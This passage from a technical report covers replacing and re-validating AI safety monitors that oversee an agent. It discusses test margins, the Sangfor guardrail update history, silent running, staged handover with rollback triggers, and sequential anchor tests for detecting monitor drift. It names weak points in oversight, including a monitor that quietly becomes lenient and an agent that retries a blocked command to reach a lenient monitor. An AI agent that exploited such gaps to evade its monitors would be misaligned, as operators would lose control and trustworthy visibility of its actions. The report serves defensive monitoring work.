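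Another option is to limit the cumulative loss, for example to 4 points over two years. Dividing such a limit into a separate margin for each replacement quickly becomes impractical. A 2-point limit split across ten replacements allows 0.2 points for each, and testing for a margin that small would take about 78,500 dangerous cases, instead of the 785 needed for a 2-point margin.

The operator could instead add up the measured losses. If every comparison uses the same cases, the sum equals the difference between the first monitor and the last, so the operator might as well compare those two directly. If each comparison uses 785 new cases, the errors accumulate, and after ten replacements the total is uncertain by about 4.4 points either way, which is more than the whole budget.

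Spreading an error budget over releases limits the chance of wrongly accepting a successor, but it doesn't stop losses smaller than the test's margin from adding up. If ten successors are each 2 points worse than their predecessors, and each is tested at the 2.5% level with a 2-point margin, there is a 22% chance that at least one passes. Testing each at the 0.25% level keeps that chance below 2.5%, but raises the number of dangerous cases needed from 785 to about 1,330.

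For an operator with few dangerous cases, the fixed reference is the best option. The acceptance rule could include one more test, in which the confidence interval must rule out a loss of 4 points from the best monitor so far. Verdicts probably differ more between monitors several replacements apart, but even at 8% discordance, about 390 dangerous cases are enough for 80% power. The false-alarm step doesn't need a similar test. Its 3% ceiling doesn't depend on the previous monitor, so it also limits the buildup of false alarms that a ban on loosened verdicts can cause over repeated replacements.

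### A guardrail updated six times

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, report what happened to a real safety classifier over six updates between April and June 2026. The Chinese security company Sangfor uses it to screen what people send to language models and what the models answer. When a new threat gets past the classifier, a largely automatic system generates training examples, retrains the classifier and tests the result, usually within 16 to 24 hours. The table gives each version's F1 score in percent, and each row starts with the first version trained on that threat:

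| Threat | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 96.7 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | | | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | | | | 98.6 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | | | | | 98.4 | 97.9 |
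| Harmful requests disguised as mathematics | | | | | | 97.0 |

The score for classical Chinese fell three times in a row, by 1.4 points in total, and then recovered. None of the older threats ended more than 0.6 points below its starting score. Scores on the general benchmarks varied more. The score on OpenAI's moderation benchmark fell by 4 points with v4 and had recovered most of that by v6.

Sangfor's release rule would have allowed much larger losses. A new version needs an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat and can score up to 5 points lower than its immediate predecessor on any older one. Over five further updates, the score for classical Chinese could have fallen by 25 points. Sangfor trains every version from the same base model on all the data kept from earlier rounds, which probably prevented such a drop. An operator who prompts a rented model can't train it this way, and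 so needs a fixed reference more.

The F1 score can also be a poor measure of changes in detection. On role-play requests, training raised it from 84 to 98, but sensitivity rose only from 97.4% to 97.7%. Almost all of the gain came from a drop in the false alarm rate from 66.9% to 1.7%. Conversely, a drop in F1 from 99 to 94 is within Sangfor's limit, but for a classifier with no false alarms it would mean that sensitivity fell from 98% to 89%.

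### Running the successor silently

A successor that passes tests on recorded cases can still fail in live use, for example because the live system sends it less context. The operator can check for this by running both monitors on the same live actions for a week or two, with only the incumbent's verdicts taking effect.

Silent running gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the agent takes 30,000 actions a day, B will raise about 790 flags a day, nearly all false alarms. One day's count is enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points without labels. The operator should still run the trial for at least a full week, because traffic varies from day to day. The trial will also show slow responses and unreadable answers.

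Silent running reveals much less about detection. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, two weeks of traffic contain about 42 dangerous actions. People could read all the loosened verdicts. For Successor A, they would read about 1,770, including about five lost catches. For Successor B, they would read about 4,420 and probably find no lost catches. Silent running might therefore expose a bad successor, but it can't replace the sensitivity test. Planting a few known dangerous actions in a safe copy of the live system is an easier way to check that the successor receives everything it needs.

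### Handing over and going back

Silent running also can't show what the agent will try instead when the new monitor blocks an action. The operator can find out by first letting the new monitor take over a small share of sessions, starting with those where the agent can do the least harm. Each session should stay with one monitor, because if the system chose a monitor at random for every action, an agent that retried a blocked command might reach the more lenient one.

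A tenth of the traffic contains only about one dangerous action every three days, so this stage mostly tests the workload and the agent's behavior. For the riskiest actions, the operator can run both monitors during the handover and block anything either one flags.

The operator should decide before the switch what would make them return to the incumbent. Guiding principles from the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators call for ways to detect a failing change and then reverse or stop it. In the worked example, the conditions could be more than 900 flags a day on three days in one week, a confirmed failure on the must-catch list, or too many unreadable answers. If the new monitor misses an incident, the operator should run the case through both monitors before deciding whether to switch back, because the incumbent might have missed it too.

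The operator can go back to the incumbent only while its model is still available. If the provider gives 60 days' notice and the operator switches on day 45, the operator has only 15 days to notice problems and switch back. If the service withdraws old models from customers who stop using them, the operator also has to keep sending the incumbent some traffic. The operator needs to save the incumbent's prompt, threshold and settings together, because the old model with a new prompt is another untested monitor. Once the model is retired, the operator can only switch to another candidate that has passed or reduce the agent's permissions.

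The new monitor should run on a pinned version, requested by an exact, usually dated, model name instead of a general one that the provider can point to a newer model. With an open-weight model, the operator can store the weights and check their hash. Logging the version reported with each verdict helps incident investigators identify which model judged the action. Pinning protects against announced upgrades, but a model hosted by a provider can still change under the same name.

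### Has the agent changed, or the monitor?

Suppose a month after the switch, flags rise from 790 to 1,000 a day. Either the agent is behaving worse or the monitor has become stricter. A fall is just as ambiguous and more dangerous, because a monitor that has become too lenient makes the agent look better behaved.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations by having the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled anchor cases at regular intervals. Changes in the system being judged can't affect these cases. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

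It is hard to tell when a shift is too large to be chance. The usual method repeats an ordinary significance test on the most recent results every time a new result arrives. Each test can raise a false alarm, and over a long period one becomes likely. Li's sequential test, which works like a series of fair bets, avoids this problem, as do Balachandran's intervals.

If a monitor normally misses 10% of its dangerous anchors, a gambler can start with a stake of 1 and bet that the monitor has become worse. Each miss multiplies the stake by 2.2, and each catch multiplies it by 0.867. If the monitor hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.2 + 0.9 × 0.867, or 1, so the gambler has no advantage. The stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an operator who raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even when checking after every anchor.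 Li sets the size of each bet from the earlier results and bets in both directions, since a judge can become harsher or more lenient.

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 assistant replies, with a change after the first 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth reply. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised scores on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 replies after the change. On a dataset of summaries, it detected the same change in 50 of 60 runs.

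When nothing changed, the method raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset. The usual rolling test did so in 75% of runs on the replies and 67% on the summaries.

The number of anchors made a large difference. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 replies, the method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 4 of 60 runs. Using too few anchors can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. A second test checks for falling scores in the system's own output, and a harsher judge can trigger it before the anchors show that the judge has changed. In one experiment with an artificially harsher judge and the smaller anchor set, Li's method attributed the drop in scores to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

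It helps to wait for the anchor results before attributing a change to the system. When a new prompt made the judge stricter, the method gave the right explanation in 110 of 120 runs, using the larger anchor set and waiting for up to 300 replies. The system had also changed in half of those runs, but the method then reports only the judge's change, because the judge's other scores are no longer reliable.

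Li's judges scored the quality of replies and summaries, not danger, so a safety monitor may need more or fewer anchors. As a rough guide from the betting example, if sensitivity fell from 90% to 78%, the stake would reach 20 after about 50 dangerous anchors on average. A fall of 2 points would take about 1,400, even with bets chosen to detect a fall of that size. An operator who rescored 100 dangerous anchors a day would notice the large fall within a day and the small one in about two weeks. The operator can detect a rise in false alarms in the same way, using harmless anchors.

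If the anchors show no change, the next step is to check the traffic. Afdideh and colleagues compared new patient data with old data from the same hospital, a method that requires no labels. Their check raised no alarms on further data from that hospital. On data from another hospital, it raised an alarm for every batch of 500 patients but for only 11% of batches of 200. A similar check on an agent's actions could show that they have changed, but people would still have to read a sample of the new flags to learn whether the agent has become more dangerous.
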